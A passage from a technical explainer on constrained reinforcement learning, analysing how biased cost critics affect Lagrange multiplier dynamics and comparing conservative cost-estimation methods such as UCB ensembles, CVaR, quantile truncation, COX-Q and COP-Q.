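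The engineer freezes the policy, collects 1,000 episodes for testing only, and trains the critic on other fresh data. The bias on the test episodes shrinks from −0.58 to −0.50 after 10,000 critic updates and −0.47 after 20,000, then is still −0.47 after 40,000. If the critic were only lagging behind the policy, 40,000 updates would have removed nearly all of the bias, even if each closed only 0.02 percent of the gap. The remaining bias has a 95 percent interval from −0.72 to −0.22, and in the highest fifth the bias is −2.3 with a standard error of 0.57. A new network fitted directly to realized costs has no clear bias in that group, so the critic's bias there comes from the bootstrapped target.

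The target code takes the lower of two critics' predictions. Someone had copied it from the reward critic, where the lower prediction is the cautious one. The engineer rejects checkpoint 5, corrects the target, and resumes training from checkpoint 2, the last one with a realized cost under the budget. Updating the policy more slowly or adding critic updates would have left most of the bias. The engineer starts a new chart for the corrected critic, with $M_k$ reset to 1.

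## What an oscillating Lagrange multiplier shows about the critic

The multiplier $\lambda$ can oscillate when the critic is perfect and hold steady when the critic is badly biased. To learn anything about the critic from $\lambda$, a practitioner also has to know which cost the algorithm uses to update $\lambda$, and to plot $\lambda$ next to predicted and realized cost. Training code already logs $\lambda$, so monitoring it requires no extra episodes, while a calibration test needs thousands of fresh ones.

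### Oscillation without critic error

Let $C$ be the policy's realized cost and $\lambda^*$ the multiplier at which cost would stay at the budget. A multiplier above $\lambda^*$ makes cost fall, and we can assume that it falls faster the larger the excess. The dual update meanwhile raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the violation. With $t$ counting updates,

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -\kappa\,(\lambda - \lambda^*), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \alpha\,(C - d),$$

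where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the policy reacts to the multiplier. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{d^2C}{dt^2} = -\kappa\alpha\,(C - d).$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. Its solutions are

$$C = d + A\cos\omega t, \qquad \lambda = \lambda^* + \frac{\alpha A}{\omega}\sin\omega t, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{\kappa\alpha}.$$

The multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after cost does. It rises as long as cost exceeds the budget, so it peaks just as cost falls back to the budget, and it then pushes cost well below it.

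With $\alpha = 0.002$, $\kappa = 5$ and $\lambda^* = 0.5$, one cycle takes 63 updates. If the hazard robot's cost swings between 15 and 35, $\lambda$ swings between 0.3 and 0.7. No critic appears in these equations. The swings come from the policy's slow response. If cost settled immediately after each change in $\lambda$, a small $\alpha$ would bring $\lambda$ to $\lambda^*$ without overshooting.

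Stooke and colleagues built on a 1988 analysis of oscillations by John Platt and Alan Barr and found the same pattern in deep reinforcement learning. On DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task with a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, 90 degrees out of phase. They updated the multiplier using costs sampled from episodes, so an error in the level of the critic's estimates could not have caused the swings. But the plot shows only the cost and the multiplier, so it does not establish that the critic was accurate.

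Real training usually has some damping, which adds a term $-\mu(C-d)$ to the first equation and makes the oscillations decay. Platt and Barr proved convergence when the damping is positive in every direction, which depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint. Neural-network policies are not guaranteed to meet this condition. Noise can also sustain oscillations despite damping. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, as the tail results in the previous section imply for CPO, the average of 25 episodes has a standard error of 8, and the noise in each average disturbs $\lambda$ again.

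A practitioner can change $\alpha$ to test whether the multiplier loop is causing the cost to oscillate. If damping and delay are small, quadrupling $\alpha$ should halve the length of a cycle. If the cycle length doesn't change, something else is the cause.

### How delay makes the swings grow

Suppose the multiplier responds to the cost from $\tau$ updates ago. For a short delay, $C(t-\tau) \approx C - \tau\,dC/dt$, and the equation with damping becomes

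$$\frac{d^2C}{dt^2} + (\mu - \kappa\alpha\tau)\frac{dC}{dt} + \kappa\alpha\,(C - d) = 0.$$

The delay subtracts $\kappa\alpha\tau$ from the damping. If $\tau$ exceeds $\mu/(\kappa\alpha)$, the net damping is negative and the swings grow. In the example above, with $\mu = 0$, a delay of 2.5 updates makes each swing about 2.2 times as large as the one a cycle earlier.

A lagging critic causes such a delay when the multiplier follows its predictions. A critic that closes a fraction $\eta$ of its gap at each update trails by about $1/\eta$ updates, which is 50 for the 2 percent used earlier. That is too long for the short-delay formula, but the three equations for cost, multiplier and prediction have an exact stability condition:

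$$\mu\,(\mu + \eta) > \kappa\alpha.$$

With $\kappa\alpha = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.02$, the swings grow unless $\mu$ exceeds about 0.09. Without the lag, any positive damping would be enough.

At exactly that threshold, a cycle takes 148 updates, and the critic's predictions swing only 43 percent as far as realized cost and lag it by about 27 updates. If realized cost moves between 15 and 35, predicted cost moves between about 21 and 29. The multiplier reaches its lowest point when the prediction crosses 25 on the way up, and by then realized cost is 34. When the swings are steady, a delay can be detected by comparing realized cost with the budget at each peak and trough of $\lambda$. The two should be close, and if realized cost is far past the budget, the loop contains a delay.

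The delay can come from sources other than the critic. Averaging the last $n$ batches of episodes gives data with an average age of $(n-1)/2$ batches, so a window of ten adds a delay of 4.5 batches. Long episodes add more, because when an episode that spans 100 policy updates ends, its data come from policies that are 50 updates old on average. Averaging reduces the noise that sustains small swings, but the delay it adds also reduces damping.

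### Which cost the multiplier follows

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) run PPO-Lagrangian on driving tasks and update $\lambda$ from the mean cost of the episodes completed in each epoch of 20,000 steps. Other algorithms update the multiplier from predicted costs. When SafeDreamer trains its policy inside a world model, a learned simulator of the environment, it updates the multiplier from the cost of simulated episodes. CA-MAMBA, which Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) introduce in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, also trains policies in a world model but updates the multiplier from real episodes.

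| Algorithm | Cost used to update the multiplier | Type |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier (Stooke and colleagues) | Sampled episode costs | Realized |
| PPO-Lagrangian (Tetteh and Fleming) | Mean of the episodes completed in the epoch | Realized |
| RADPO (Simsir and colleagues) | Mean of the last ten batches of completed episodes | Realized |
| CA-MAMBA (Shmueli and Shperberg) | The latest completed episode | Realized |
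| SafeDreamer, training in its world model | Simulated episodes | Predicted |
| Off-policy primal-dual method (Wu and colleagues) | Upper confidence bound of several critics, averaged over the replay buffer | Predicted |

The name "PID-Lagrangian SAC", used in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes how $\lambda$ responds but not which cost it responds to. The safety cost in that paper is also computed from a learned function, so even a total from real episodes would contain that function's errors.

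Shmueli and Shperberg compared the two types of update on a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight units, with a limit of zero lost units. After 100,000 steps, the multiplier had reached 0.54 with measured costs and 0.22 with simulated ones. The average cost was 2.05 with measured costs and 2.49 with simulated ones, but three runs per version, with standard deviations of about 0.4, are too few to establish that difference. The gap between the multipliers is much clearer and is consistent with a world model that predicts too little cost, although measured and simulated costs could also differ in horizon or discounting. Because cost can't fall below a limit of zero, neither multiplier could decrease, so the experiment doesn't show where the two versions would settle under an ordinary, nonzero limit.

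### A steady multiplier with cost above the budget

A multiplier updated from the critic's estimate settles where realized cost is $d - b$, as the first section showed, so an underestimate of 10 leaves the robot at 35 hazard steps per episode. With enough damping, the multiplier and the predicted cost are both flat at that point, and a log of only those two would look the same with a perfect critic.

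The underestimate often grows with the cost. Shmueli and Shperberg compared simulated with realized cost over windows of 14 steps and found that the world model underestimated the cost in 17 of 18 runs. The exception had almost no realized cost. The shortfall was 33 percent of realized cost on the StarCraft battle and 35 percent on a simulated running robot with a cost limit of 25. If a critic underestimated an episode's cost by 35 percent and its estimates were used to update the multiplier, the realized cost would settle at $25/0.65 = 38.5$.

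They also prove an exact formula for the shortfall over $H$ simulated steps:

$$J_c - \hat J_c = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t)\big).$$

$B_c$ is the average shortfall in the predicted cost of the current step. $B_V$ is the average shortfall in the predicted remaining cost caused by predicting the wrong next state. In the StarCraft battle, errors in predicting the current step's cost were less than 1 percent of realized cost, so testing one-step cost predictions would have missed nearly all of the problem.

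The same arithmetic applies outside Lagrangian methods. In *RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a robot hand chooses between two proposed actions by comparing each one's predicted remaining cost with what is left of the episode's budget. If the predictions are off by at most $\varepsilon$, an action predicted to stay within budget can take the expected total cost up to $d + \varepsilon$.

When the multiplier follows realized cost, a constant bias has no such effect, but the critic's slope still matters. If the critic's estimates capture only 60 percent of every cost difference, the multiplier compensates by settling at $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$ rather than 0.5. Before it settles, each swing cycle takes about 81 updates instead of 63. Neither number is enough on its own to detect the error, since nobody knows the correct $\lambda^*$ in advance.

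### A climbing multiplier with unchanged cost

The multiplier can compensate only if the critic predicts some difference in cost between actions. If the critic predicts a fraction $s$ of the true difference, $\kappa$ in the oscillator falls to $s\kappa$. At $s = 0$, the policy does not respond to $\lambda$, and the multiplier increases linearly.

Shmueli and Shperberg construct a one-step problem in which the learned cost function does not detect the unsafe action, so the policy update has no direction that reduces cost. The multiplier grows without bound and the policy stays unsafe, even though the multiplier follows measured cost.

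The narrow gap from the section on underestimation, with its expected cost of 1 per trip, makes a concrete version. Suppose that driving through earns a reward of 1, that going around earns 0.5 and costs nothing, and that the budget is 0.2 per trip. A critic that has never seen the robot get stuck predicts zero cost for both routes, so their scores are

$$1 - \lambda \times 0 = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 - \lambda \times 0 = 0.5.$$

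The robot always drives through the gap. Its average cost exceeds the budget by 0.8, so with $\alpha = 0.02$ the multiplier rises by an average of 0.016 per update. After 1,000 updates the multiplier has reached 16, but the gap still scores 1 and the detour 0.5. With an accurate critic, the gap's score would be $1 - \lambda$, and the detour would score higher after about 32 updates.

This failure is temporary if the critic only lacks data, because the robot keeps driving through the gap and will eventually get stuck often enough for the critic to learn. It is permanent if the critic's inputs do not distinguish the two routes. Some implementations, such as CA-MAMBA, rescale cost advantages to a standard deviation of 1. If the critic barely distinguishes the routes, this rescaling amplifies the noise that reaches the policy, so cost may wander instead of remaining constant.

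A climbing multiplier does not prove that the critic is blind, though. The budget may be impossible to meet, or $\lambda$ may not yet be high enough for the policy to prefer the safer action. A high multiplier can also increase the cost. In the StarCraft battle, the team also incurs a cost for its surviving units if the episode ends with enemies alive. Fixing the multiplier at 0, 1 and 5 gave average costs of 5.28, 1.75 and 8.00. At 5 the agents avoided combat and won no battles, so they incurred the full cost of eight units. A PID-controlled multiplier climbed to 8.28 and had the same result. Once the agents have stopped fighting, raising the multiplier further only reinforces the avoidance that causes the cost.

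The forced-action test from the previous section can tell a blind critic from these other cases.

### What a budget-tracking bound guarantees

RADPO, the method that Simsir and colleagues propose, comes with a bound on average cost that requires no convergence of the policy or critics. Its multiplier starts at $\lambda_0$, follows the rule

$$\lambda_{j+1} = \lambda_j + \eta_\lambda\,\frac{\hat J_j - d}{d},$$

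and stays between 0 and a cap $\lambda_{\max}$. Here $\hat J_j$ is the recent average of realized episode costs and $\eta_\lambda$ is the step size. Every violation leaves a trace in $\lambda$. Adding up $N$ updates makes the intermediate values cancel, and raising negative values to zero can only increase $\lambda$. If the multiplier never hits its cap,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\hat J_j \;\le\; d + \frac{d\,(\lambda_N - \lambda_0)}{\eta_\lambda N} \;\le\; d + \frac{d\,(\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_0)}{\eta_\lambda N}.$$

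The right-hand version is the published one, and the middle expression, which comes from the same proof, uses the final multiplier from the log.

The bound can be loose at the length of a real run. On PointGoal1, Simsir and colleagues trained for 3 million steps with a multiplier step size of $\eta_\lambda = 0.005$, a cap of 10 and a starting value of 0. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, this allows at most 3,000 multiplier updates, and the published bound is $25 + 16.7 = 41.7$. On CarGoal1, where the step size was 0.055, the bound is 26.5.

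Suppose the critic is blind and cost stays at 40 for the whole PointGoal1 run. The multiplier rises by $0.005 \times 15/25 = 0.003$ per update and reaches 9 at the end, still below the cap. The average cost of 40 satisfies the bound even though the controller never reduces cost. In a longer run, $\lambda$ would hit the cap and the bound would no longer apply. Shmueli and Shperberg prove a similar result without a cap. They show that average cost meets the limit in the long run if $\lambda$ grows more slowly than linearly. The blind critic fails this condition because its constant cost makes $\lambda$ grow linearly.

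Individual policies may exceed the budget even when the long-run average meets it. For example, costs that alternate between 0 and 50 meet a budget of 25 on average. Simsir and colleagues state that their result covers only the statistic supplied to the multiplier and does not guarantee that any particular policy or episode is safe. The result also gives no information about the critic, because the critic is not part of the proof. If the multiplier were updated from the critic's estimates instead, the same sum would bound the average *predicted* cost, and the realized average could exceed the predicted average by the critic's entire underestimate.

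### Why Adam hides the size of a violation

The bound above relies on each change in $\lambda$ being proportional to the violation. Many implementations instead update $\lambda$ with Adam, an optimizer that divides a running average of the violations, $\hat m$, by the square root of a running average of their squares, $\hat v$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta_1\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}\right).$$

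On the first update, the ratio is 1 or −1 regardless of the violation's size. Tetteh and Fleming report two runs of one driving task that exceeded the budget by 45.45 and 150.40 in the first epoch. In both, $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.036, a step equal to the learning rate of 0.035. Constant violations of 5 and 50 per epoch would likewise produce the same multiplier curve, reaching about 1.75 after 50 epochs. The slope of $\lambda$ in such a log shows the direction of recent violations but not their size.

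Adam also delays the multiplier's response. In a long run with the usual settings, $\hat m$ gives the latest violation a weight of only 10 percent, and the violations it averages are about nine updates old on average. If a run exceeds the budget by 150 in its first epoch and then stays 5 below it, $\lambda$ keeps rising for another 13 epochs. A reader who assumed a proportional update might blame the continued rise on a lagging critic, even though the multiplier received accurate costs throughout.

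For the same reason, a small error in the cost estimate matters early on mainly if it reverses the sign of the violation. Tetteh and Fleming incidentally tested a tiny error when they added an image model's danger score to the measured violation, which in theory tightened the budget by 0.0012. The added term never exceeded 0.005 and never reversed the sign of a nonzero violation; the median absolute violation was 15.2. Replaying the updates without the term changed $\lambda$ by at most 0.00036. A critic that predicts 24 when the realized cost is 26 does reverse the sign, and Adam's first update then moves $\lambda$ a full step in the wrong direction.

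Simsir and colleagues apply Adam to $\log\lambda$ in their SAC-Lagrangian baseline, which limits each update to a small percentage of $\lambda$. For the speed-limit and circle tasks, they list a learning rate of 0.0001 and one update per completed episode. At that rate, 1,000 consecutive increases raise $\lambda$ by only about 10 percent, so $\lambda$ can stay nearly flat during a large and lasting constraint violation.

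### Reading the three traces together

The table below assumes that predicted and realized cost are on the same scale and come from the same checkpoints, and that the log also records the cost and optimizer used to update $\lambda$. Each row lists the most likely causes, which the frozen-policy and forced-action tests from the previous section can confirm or rule out.

| Multiplier λ | Predicted cost | Realized cost | Likely cause |
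|---|---|---|---|
| Swings, and turns when realized cost crosses the budget | Close to realized cost | Swings around the budget | Weak damping or noisy cost samples, with no critic error needed |
| Swings, and turns when predicted cost crosses the budget | Smaller and later swings than realized cost | Swings around the budget, possibly growing | A lagging critic that drives λ |
| Swings, and turns well after realized cost crosses the budget | Close to realized cost | Swings around the budget, possibly growing | Old episodes, a long averaging window or Adam's running average |
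| Falls or stays at zero | Below the budget | Above the budget | An underestimating critic that drives λ |
| Flat and positive | At the budget | Steady above the budget | The same bias after training has settled |
| Flat and positive | Steady above or below the budget | At the budget | A biased critic, with λ following realized cost |
| Climbs steadily | Nearly the same for every action | Steady above the budget | A critic that is blind to the difference in cost |
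| Climbs steadily | Differs correctly between actions | Steady above the budget | λ still too low, or a budget that no policy can meet |
| Climbs | Lower for the costlier action | Rises with λ | A critic that ranks actions wrongly |
| Climbs | Differs correctly between actions | Falls, then rises with λ | A multiplier so high that the agent abandons the task, where doing so is itself costly |
| Nearly flat | Close to realized cost | Far above the budget | A step size that is too small, especially with Adam on log λ |

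## Making the cost estimate conservative

One way to correct a critic that underestimates cost is to deliberately raise its estimates. An algorithm can use the raised estimates in the policy update, the dual update, or the critic's training target. The first two uses apply the increase once, but an increase in the training target compounds as bootstrapping passes it from state to state.

### Adding a multiple of the spread

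Wu and colleagues train $E$ cost critics and use their mean plus $k$ standard deviations, the upper confidence bound (UCB) from the section on checkpoints:

$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}} = \bar Q_c + k\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\big(\hat Q_c^{\,i} - \bar Q_c\big)^2}.$$

Their method, CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), uses this bound in both the policy update and the dual update. The critics have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their initial weights. Ideally, their estimates match where the data determine the cost well and diverge where data are scarce, which makes the margin largest there.

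Suppose the standard deviation averages 0.5 on the hazard task, the converted budget is 2.50, and the critics' mean is accurate. Training then settles where the bound equals 2.50, so the realized discounted cost is $2.50 - 0.5k$. With $k = 0.5$ the robot uses 22.5 of its 25 allowed hazard steps, and with $k = 2$ it uses 15.

If the mean instead has the bias of −0.79 from the worked checkpoint, $k = 1.58$ would cancel it exactly. But nobody knows the right $k$ in advance, and it changes. If the standard deviation later falls to 0.1 while the bias remains, $k = 1.58$ leaves the robot about 6 hazard steps over budget.

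Wu and colleagues compared $k$ = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on PointButton2 and Hopper, with six random seeds. Costs oscillated more with the bound alone than with CAL, which combines $k = 0.5$ with an extra penalty on the excess cost. Even $k = 2$ led to more violations during training than CAL. The oscillator in the previous section suggests that a larger $k$ is a poor substitute for the penalty because a constant margin lowers the level around which cost oscillates but adds no damping.

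The right amount of caution also depends on how often the critics train. Li and colleagues point out that CAL's original experiments used 20 updates per environment step with dense cost signals, such as the robot's speed. They found that this many updates quickly made the policy too cautious when the cost was only 0 or 1, so they ran CAL with one update per step.

### Taking the higher of two critics

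With two critics, an algorithm can simply use the higher prediction:

$$\max(\hat Q_c^1, \hat Q_c^2) = \frac{\hat Q_c^1 + \hat Q_c^2}{2} + \frac{|\hat Q_c^1 - \hat Q_c^2|}{2}.$$

The last term is the standard deviation of the two values, so this is the UCB with $E = 2$ and $k = 1$. Predictions of 1.6 and 2.2 have a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the estimate is $1.9 + 0.3 = 2.2$. If the two critics' errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, at least one critic overestimates the cost 75 percent of the time.

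Fujimoto and colleagues' original version for rewards puts the more cautious prediction into the training target. Doing the same with costs reverses the earlier calculation of compounding bias. With independent errors of standard deviation 0.1, the higher of two predictions is too high by 0.0564 on average. If fresh noise entered at every backup and $\gamma$ were 0.99, the estimate would end up too high by

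$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0564}{1 - 0.99} \approx 5.6,$$

more than twice the robot's discounted cost at its budget. This is again an extreme case, but it shows why a margin that looks harmless in one prediction can become excessive in the target.

The margin produced by a given $k$ also depends on the number of critics. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, the formula's standard deviation averages 56 percent of the true value with two critics, 72 percent with three, 84 percent with five and 92 percent with ten. Going from two critics to ten at the same $k$ therefore increases the average margin by about 64 percent.

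### Using the mean of the worst outcomes

A critic that predicts the distribution of future cost can supply its CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\epsilon = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_{1-\epsilon}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the predicted quantile at probability level $u$. Suppose a critic predicts eight quantiles: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 8. Their mean is 2.5. The CVaR at 50 percent is the mean of the top four, 4.25, and the CVaR at 25 percent is 6.

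Qisong Yang and colleagues used CVaR in Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) in 2021, and a 2023 version of the method estimates CVaR from predicted quantiles.

The UCB margin depends on disagreement between critics, which should shrink as data accumulate, whereas the CVaR margin depends on the spread of the cost distribution, which reflects chance in the environment and remains even if the critic is perfect. In the example, the mean cost of 2.5 is exactly on budget, but the CVaR at 50 percent would far exceed a limit of 2.50. Limiting CVaR is appropriate if the designer wants to limit bad outcomes, but it is an arbitrary correction for critic bias because the margin depends on how variable the costs are and not on how wrong the critic is.

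Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, bound how far critic error can distort the CVaR. If $\delta$ is the root mean square error of the predicted quantiles, then

$$\big|\text{CVaR}_\epsilon - \widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\epsilon\big| \le \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.3$, the largest possible error is 0.42 at $\epsilon = 0.5$, 0.95 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 3.0 at $\epsilon = 0.01$. The bound loosens as $\epsilon$ shrinks because the average error across all quantiles can be small even when the error in the few tail quantiles is large. Keswani and colleagues use the critic's CVaR in the policy update but update the multiplier from the CVaR of recent episode costs, so the critic's errors don't enter the multiplier update.

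Their results on simulated robots with a speed limit, averaged over five seeds, show that such a policy can stay far below the budget. With a cost budget of 25, the four-legged Ant had a mean cost of 3.57 under their method and 10.60 under WCSAC, and HalfCheetah had a cost of zero under both. Returns did not suffer in comparison with the other methods, and their method had the highest return on both robots. A cautious policy loses little reward on such tasks because the robot can run just below the speed limit.

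### Dropping the lowest quantiles

COX-Q (Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning), the method that Li and colleagues propose, can also raise the cost estimate by truncation. It adapts Truncated Quantile Critics, a 2020 method by Arsenii Kuznetsov and colleagues that pools the quantiles from several reward critics, sorts them and drops the highest. For costs, COX-Q drops the $k_c$ lowest. If $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(n)}$ are the pooled values, the remaining mean is

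$$\hat Q_c^{\text{trunc}} = \frac{1}{n-k_c}\sum_{i=k_c+1}^{n} z_{(i)}.$$

Dropping the two lowest of the eight quantiles above raises the mean from 2.5 to 3.25. This new mean equals the CVaR at 75 percent, so truncation is a mild form of CVaR. Changing the number of dropped values adjusts the estimate more finely than choosing the higher of two critics.

For the speed-limit tasks, Li and colleagues use five critics with 25 quantiles each and set $k_c = 5$. If $k_c$ is the number of values dropped from the pooled list, as their description implies, truncation removes 4 percent of the list. When the dropped values are all zero, a mean of 2.5 rises to 2.60. This small increase can compound because Truncated Quantile Critics apply truncation in the training target. Truncation has no effect if every predicted quantile is zero, which can happen when the critics' training data contain no nonzero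 costs.

The other half of COX-Q governs exploration. The agent shifts its average action towards higher optimistic reward estimates, and a step rule shortens the shift when it would take the predicted cost over the limit. Suppose the converted limit is 1.0, the mean predicted cost is 0.9, and shifting the action by one unit raises the predicted cost by 0.5. The rule then allows a shift of at most 0.2 units. If predictions are 0.3 too low, the true cost is already 1.2, and the rule should allow no shift.

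The rule uses the mean prediction rather than a raised estimate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule cannot control exploration costs effectively while the critics are unreliable. As a partial safeguard, COX-Q reduces the maximum move when recent realized costs exceed the limit.

### What the COX-Q experiments tested

COX-Q truncated the cost quantiles only on the speed-limit tasks. There, over ten seeds, it quickly reached test costs near zero and had high returns. Li and colleagues credit truncation and the method's reuse of old data for test costs well below the budget. They varied the exploration strategy but did not run COX-Q with $k_c = 0$ on these tasks, so the effect of truncation alone is unknown. The size of the unused budget is also unclear, because the limit per episode is 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix.

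Li and colleagues turned truncation off for the five navigation tasks because dropping too many quantiles can suppress learning when rewards and costs are sparse. In the policy and dual updates, they used a CVaR-based upper bound from the top 16 of 32 quantiles. With a budget of 10, costs in training and testing settled below the limit, and returns matched or exceeded those of the other off-policy methods. The bias also approached zero by the end, as described in the section on underestimation. Because truncation was off, these results provide no evidence about its effect.

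Li and colleagues attribute the better estimates to pooling the quantiles, but COX-Q also differed from some baselines in its number of critics and in its cost penalty. They computed the bias from the cost critics' outputs but did not say whether they used the mean or the upper bound. If they used the upper bound, the mean must still have been too low even when the reported bias approached zero.

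Their printed formula for the tail estimate that guides exploration has another ambiguity. It divides the sum of the top quantiles by the total number of quantiles. In the eight-quantile example, dividing the sum of the top four by eight gives 2.13, which is less than the ordinary mean. Anyone who reuses the formula should compare it with the released code.

The driving tests used a simulator called SMARTS, where a car had to overtake on a highway or turn left through traffic without signals. A collision or leaving the road cost 10, and the limit was 0.01 per episode. Li and colleagues trained each method once, for 512,000 steps, and tested it on 2,000 episodes. ORAC, an earlier method with optimistic exploration, ran with the same type of quantile critics as COX-Q. The table gives collisions first and then episodes that ran out of time:

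| Scenario | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 / 2 | 186 / 1 | 97 / 887 | 99 / 0 |
| Intersection | 33 / 0 | 23 / 1 | 18 / 12 | 12 / 0 |
| T-junction | 55 / 0 | 36 / 17 | 28 / 86 | 21 / 5 |

COX-Q had far fewer collisions than CAL when overtaking and avoided ORAC's 887 timeouts. Its lead over ORAC at the intersection was only 6 collisions, about what chance alone would produce, even before allowing for differences between training runs. During training, CAL had fewer accidents than COX-Q in all three scenarios. At the intersection, CAL had 739 and COX-Q had 1,123.

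A limit of 0.01 allows one accident per 1,000 episodes. COX-Q had 7 accidents (collisions or road departures) per 1,000 episodes at the intersection and about 50 when overtaking. Li and colleagues chose this strict limit to keep the agent in the unsafe region, where their exploration rule matters most. COX-Q also ran without truncating the cost quantiles here, so the driving results mainly compare exploration strategies.

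### When reward and cost estimates are both cautious

Many off-policy algorithms lower the reward estimate and raise the cost estimate separately. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) argues that these margins can add up to too much caution because errors in the two estimates are often correlated. Its method measures how the reward and cost predictions vary together across critics, sets the cost margin first, and then adjusts the reward margin to account for that correlation. With a single objective and two critics, the method reduces to using the more cautious of the two critics' estimates.

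Writing out their formula for a constrained problem gives the cost estimate

$$\hat Q_c' = \bar Q_c + \beta\,\sigma_c\,\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}},$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation across critics and $\beta$ sets the amount of caution. The fraction also appeared in the calculation of how strongly the policy selects underestimated actions, so this margin grows with the pull it has to offset. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\sigma_c = 0.4$, it is 0.09 at $\lambda = 0.5$ but only 0.0002 at $\lambda = 0.001$. It therefore gives almost no protection early in a run that starts with a small multiplier, when lag and rare costs may already have made the predictions too low.

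On the speed-limit tasks, SAC-Lagrangian with a single cost critic exceeded the limit on three of four robots. On four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, CAL and a double-critic version of SAC-Lagrangian both settled at nearly zero cost and had substantially lower returns than COP-Q, which kept its cost below or close to the limit. The navigation comparison used six seeds and one update per environment step.

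The result for CAL differs from Wu and colleagues' own run on PointButton2, where training cost approached the cost limit instead of zero. The two teams used different implementations and training settings, so a value of $k$ that works in one codebase may be far too conservative in another.

Li and colleagues also tested COP-Q on robots whose episodes ended when they fell. The simulated humanoid fell in 31 of 1,000 test episodes with COP-Q, and in 912 to 970 with three other ways of using double critics. This advantage depended on a dense safety signal. When the signal recorded only whether the robot was still upright, the critics' safety predictions became too similar for COP-Q to estimate the relationship between them reliably, and training was unstable on two robots. Estimating this relationship also requires at least three critics.

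### Averaging without a margin

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes ALGD, a method whose policy is a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. ALGD averages several cost critics without adding a margin to the estimate. It makes the policy cautious through an extra quadratic penalty on excess cost.

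Averaging several critics can reduce underestimation because it reduces the noise in the cost estimates that the policy uses to select actions. In the earlier four-route example, averaging five critics with independent errors at each route reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.1 to $0.1/\sqrt5 = 0.045$ and the average shortfall from 0.103 to 0.046. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five critics share.

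Cheng and colleagues report that ALGD stayed within its cost limits on every task they tested, and generally had lower costs than CAL and the other baselines. When they varied the number of cost critics, the method remained stable without careful tuning. These results show that a constrained agent can meet its budget without a UCB, but the averaged critic may still have been miscalibrated, because the quadratic penalty could have compensated for its errors.

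### Errors that all the critics share

Suppose five critics predict 2.30, 2.35, 2.40, 2.45 and 2.50 for a state with a true cost of 3.2. Their mean of 2.40 is too low by 0.80, but their standard deviation is only 0.07. With $k = 2$, the bound (the mean plus $k$ standard deviations) is 2.54, and $k$ would have to be above 11 to reach the true cost. The standard deviation measures only how much the critics differ from one another, so it doesn't include the error they share.

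Critics trained on the same data can share errors for many reasons. They all lag behind a changing policy. If the robot has never got stuck in the narrow gap from the earlier example, every critic can predict zero cost there, which makes their spread close to zero too. COP-Q's instability with a simple upright-or-fallen signal points to the same weakness, because the critics' estimates differ little when the signal rarely changes.

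Training the critics on the same targets makes this worse. Li and colleagues name it as the main limitation of COX-Q, because pooled quantiles give all the critics strongly related updates, which may suppress their disagreement about unfamiliar states and actions. Separate targets and different samples of the data would preserve more disagreement, but the critics still could not detect a hazard that is absent from the data.

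### How caution can flatten or reverse the slope

If the bound is always at least as high as the true cost, every policy that satisfies the bound also satisfies the real constraint, but some safe policies fail the stricter test. Wu and colleagues express this as

$$\{\pi : \mathbb{E}[\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}] \le d\} \subseteq \{\pi : \mathbb{E}[Q_c^\pi] \le d\}.$$

A conservative cost estimate may exclude the best policy. In navigation, the lost reward can be large because the shortest routes to a goal pass near hazards.

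A margin that varies between actions also changes the critic's slope. In the earlier comparison, driving through the hazard had a cost of 6 and going around it had a cost of 2. If a conservative critic predicts 7 and 6, both predictions are overestimates, but the difference between them shrinks from 4 to 1. The multiplier must then reach 2 instead of 0.5 before the robot chooses the detour.

The order can even reverse. Suppose the robot often drives through the hazard, so its critics have a standard deviation of 0.2 there, and rarely takes the detour, where the standard deviation is 2.5. With $k = 2$ the bounds are

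$$6 + 2 \times 0.2 = 6.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 + 2 \times 2.5 = 7.0.$$

Raising the multiplier now pushes the robot towards the hazard. The robot then avoids the detour, so it gathers no data that would lower the critics' uncertainty about the detour. With $k = 0.5$, the bounds are 6.1 and 3.25, which are in the correct order.

### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, try to keep caution from flattening the slope. They compare their Uncertain Safety Critic with Conservative Safety Critics, a 2021 method by Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues that adds a term to the critic's training loss to make it overestimate cost. The new method weights this term by

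$$\tilde u = \log(1+u) \times \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the predicted cost is above the batch mean}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

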